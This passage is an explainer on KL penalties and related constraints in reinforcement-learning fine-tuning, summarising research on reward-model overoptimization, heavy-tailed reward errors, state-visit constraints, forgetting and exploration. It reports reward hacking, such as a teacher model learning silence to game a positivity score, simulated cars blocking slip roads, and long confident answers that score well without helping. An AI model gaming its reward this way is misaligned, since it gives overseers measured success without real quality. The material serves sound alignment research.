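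Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. For best-of-*n*, the true gain followed *d*(*a* − *bd*). They chose this formula from results up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, at about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

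At a given distance from the starting model, training with a KL penalty reached a higher score on the small reward model than training without one, but no higher true reward. The penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The same pattern appears beyond the GPT-3 models used in these experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. In teaching material on RLHF, Lambert describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. One symptom is long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

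### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues ask when a KL penalty can work in principle. They write the measured reward as the true value plus an error, and show that the answer depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

Suppose errors above *t* have a probability of 1/*t*³ under the reference model, which is heavy-tailed. A new policy can produce them with a probability of 10/*t* instead, which adds at least about 10 to the average measured reward. The cost is roughly

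(10/*t*) × log[(10/*t*)/(1/*t*³)].

At *t* = 1,000 this comes to about 0.15 nats, after a small correction for the other answers, and at *t* = 1,000,000 to about 0.0003. The policy can gain 10 points of reward with almost no KL divergence by very occasionally giving an answer whose reward is enormously wrong. The rest of its answers hardly change, so it is no more useful than the reference. With an exponential tail, where errors above *t* have probability exp(−*t*), the same change requires about 10 nats at either value of *t*.

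Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

To see which case applies, they tested two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would move the model 13.4 nats from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so worse sequences may exist.

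Light tails alone don't make these reward models safe. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which couldn't happen if the conditions of the positive result held. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails, because the features that mislead a reward model can also make an answer worse. Clipping the reward removes heavy tails, but optimizing a bounded reward can still fail, as it did in the one-in-a-million example.

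### Simple behaviour that the reference never ruled out

Developers often trust the people whose text the reference model imitates more than they trust the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because of uncertainty about what they would do. A policy that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from the model and an infinite one from the people.

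Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a twin in which the people behave the same way until some new event happens, then maximise reward. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's, or about one in a million. Both fit the recordings equally well, because the event has never happened. Once it happens, a policy can therefore switch to maximising reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

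This bound depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, but not on how long the new behaviour lasts. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are still new, and that number falls extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. One copy played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher's reward, from 0 to 1, was how positive the student's replies sounded. Instead of a penalty, the teacher had a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

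With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence fits many replies into one conversation. The teacher used most of its budget to start the silence, and continuing it took little more. With 10 nats, it fell silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same budgets, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

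This is good evidence that a budget for the whole answer is more informative than an average per token. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which assumes an imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't confirm that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe, which is a step in the argument.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the learner asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any limit on the learner's KL divergence from this reference also limits its divergence from the behaviour of the people being imitated. No practical version exists yet, and the learner would sometimes have to stop and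 wait for help.

### Constraining visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues change what the constraint measures. They assume that the measured ("proxy") reward has a correlation *r* with the true reward in the situations that a base policy visits. They then compare how often the old and new policies visit each combination of state and action, using the χ² divergence:

χ² = average over the new policy's visits of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1.

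If the new policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)],

with each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. For example, take *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25, the bound is −1.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

χ² is much harsher than KL on rare events. Always giving the one-in-a-million answer costs 13.8 nats of KL, but its χ² is about a million.

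Measuring states matters because small changes in action can add up, just as small edits could carry a robot's hand 5 centimetres off course. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

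The table gives the true reward in five tasks, as the median of five seeds. Higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No constraint | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
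| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a constraint, the policy exploited the proxy in every task. In the traffic task, where the proxy is average speed, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely. Every constrained version avoided the collapse, but constraining actions with KL brought no real improvement on glucose control or pandemic policy.

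These results use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding that weight requires knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that χ² on visited states worked over a wider range of weights, which would matter more in practice. The guarantee also depends on something unknown, because *r* can't be calculated without the true reward. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, objects that the method optimises one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for the wider class of proxies with the same correlation. It proposes optimising against that whole class.

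Constraining states adds nothing for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the user chooses the prompt and the model controls only its answer. When a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, its actions affect its later inputs, so constraining states can help.

### What predicts forgetting

Developers also want training on a new task to leave a model's other abilities intact. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The models learned the new tasks with both methods, but supervised fine-tuning damaged their old abilities much more.

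The best predictor of forgetting was *D*(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task's prompts. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. For the language models, a curve based on it explained 71%.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the reference model without a penalty because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose the reference model is wrong 60% of the time, gives correct answer B 30% of the time, and gives correct answer C 10% of the time. Keeping only the correct answers gives 75% B and 25% C, with *D*(π‖π_ref) = 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Training on supervised data where the answer is always C would move the model by 2.3 nats. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels with the smallest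 possible divergence, supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Chen and colleagues also attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised training lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points, while GRPO caused no drop. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused little forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found no large drop after removing the penalty.

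Later evidence on whether KL predicts forgetting is mixed. *TMS* (2026) reports a strong relationship. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate relationship on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six results per comparison. Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship didn't always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests looking inside the network as well, because reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities.

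There is a good reason for the prediction to fail sometimes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that forgetting depends on how the model changes on old tasks, while the usual penalty measures change on the new one. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

(range of rewards) × √(*H* × KL per token / 2),

where *H* is the maximum length of an answer and the KL is measured on the old task. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound says nothing once *H* × KL per token reaches 2 nats.

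They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, and reinforcement learning did cause forgetting. The 4-billion-parameter model's final average accuracy with GRPO was 48.5% without the penalty and 52.2% with it, but the penalty did not consistently help across three model sizes. Their method, which discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, reached 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best alternative. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped.

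Training on the model's own outputs isn't always enough to prevent forgetting in robots either. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models trained on one task after another forgot little, but only when they started from a large pretrained model and training changed just a small set of added weights.

### Finding answers the base model rarely gives

The one-in-a-million answer could also be a correct proof, in which case training should make it more likely. The KL penalty for doing so is the same whether or not the answer is correct, so the penalty is also part of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do.

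Sampling often limits learning more than the penalty does. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one 15% of the time. When all 16 fail, they get the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Shenfeld and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as limited to answers the base model already gives with non-negligible probability.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training mostly makes such answers more frequent. Their trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. Narrowed robot policies show the same pass@*k* pattern. The 2025 paper on ProRL, a method for much longer training runs, reported tasks that the trained model solved but the base model failed however many attempts it was given.

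The two findings are compatible, because they come from different training runs and tasks. It is also hard to establish that a model "cannot sample" an answer, because a language model gives almost every text some probability, and 256 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of about 1%. In practice, it matters more whether training can reach an answer that would take the base model millions of attempts. It can, at least in principle, if easier successes lead there, because the model samples from its new behaviour as it learns. EXPO's retrained base policy could likewise get from a speed of 0.2 to 0.6 in small steps. Training can't reach the answer this way if nothing short of it earns a reward.

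A penalty measured from a fixed reference works against such a climb. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO for long reasoning, drops the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length is expected to move far from where it started. Luo and colleagues tested the penalty's effect in 2026 and found that it consistently lowered accuracy on tasks the model had just learned. For a model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy was 58.7% with the penalty and 59.3% without it, a small difference that is weak evidence that the penalty limited what the model learned.

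ProRL keeps the penalty but occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, because the penalty otherwise grows until it dominates training. As with moving references in robot control, the allowed changes then add up. In the one-in-a-million example with λ = 1, the best policy gives the rare answer 2.2% of the time. Making that policy the new reference raises this to 99.8%, the same as halving λ would. This is useful if the answer is a correct proof, but the increase is just as large if the answer exploits a flaw in the reward.
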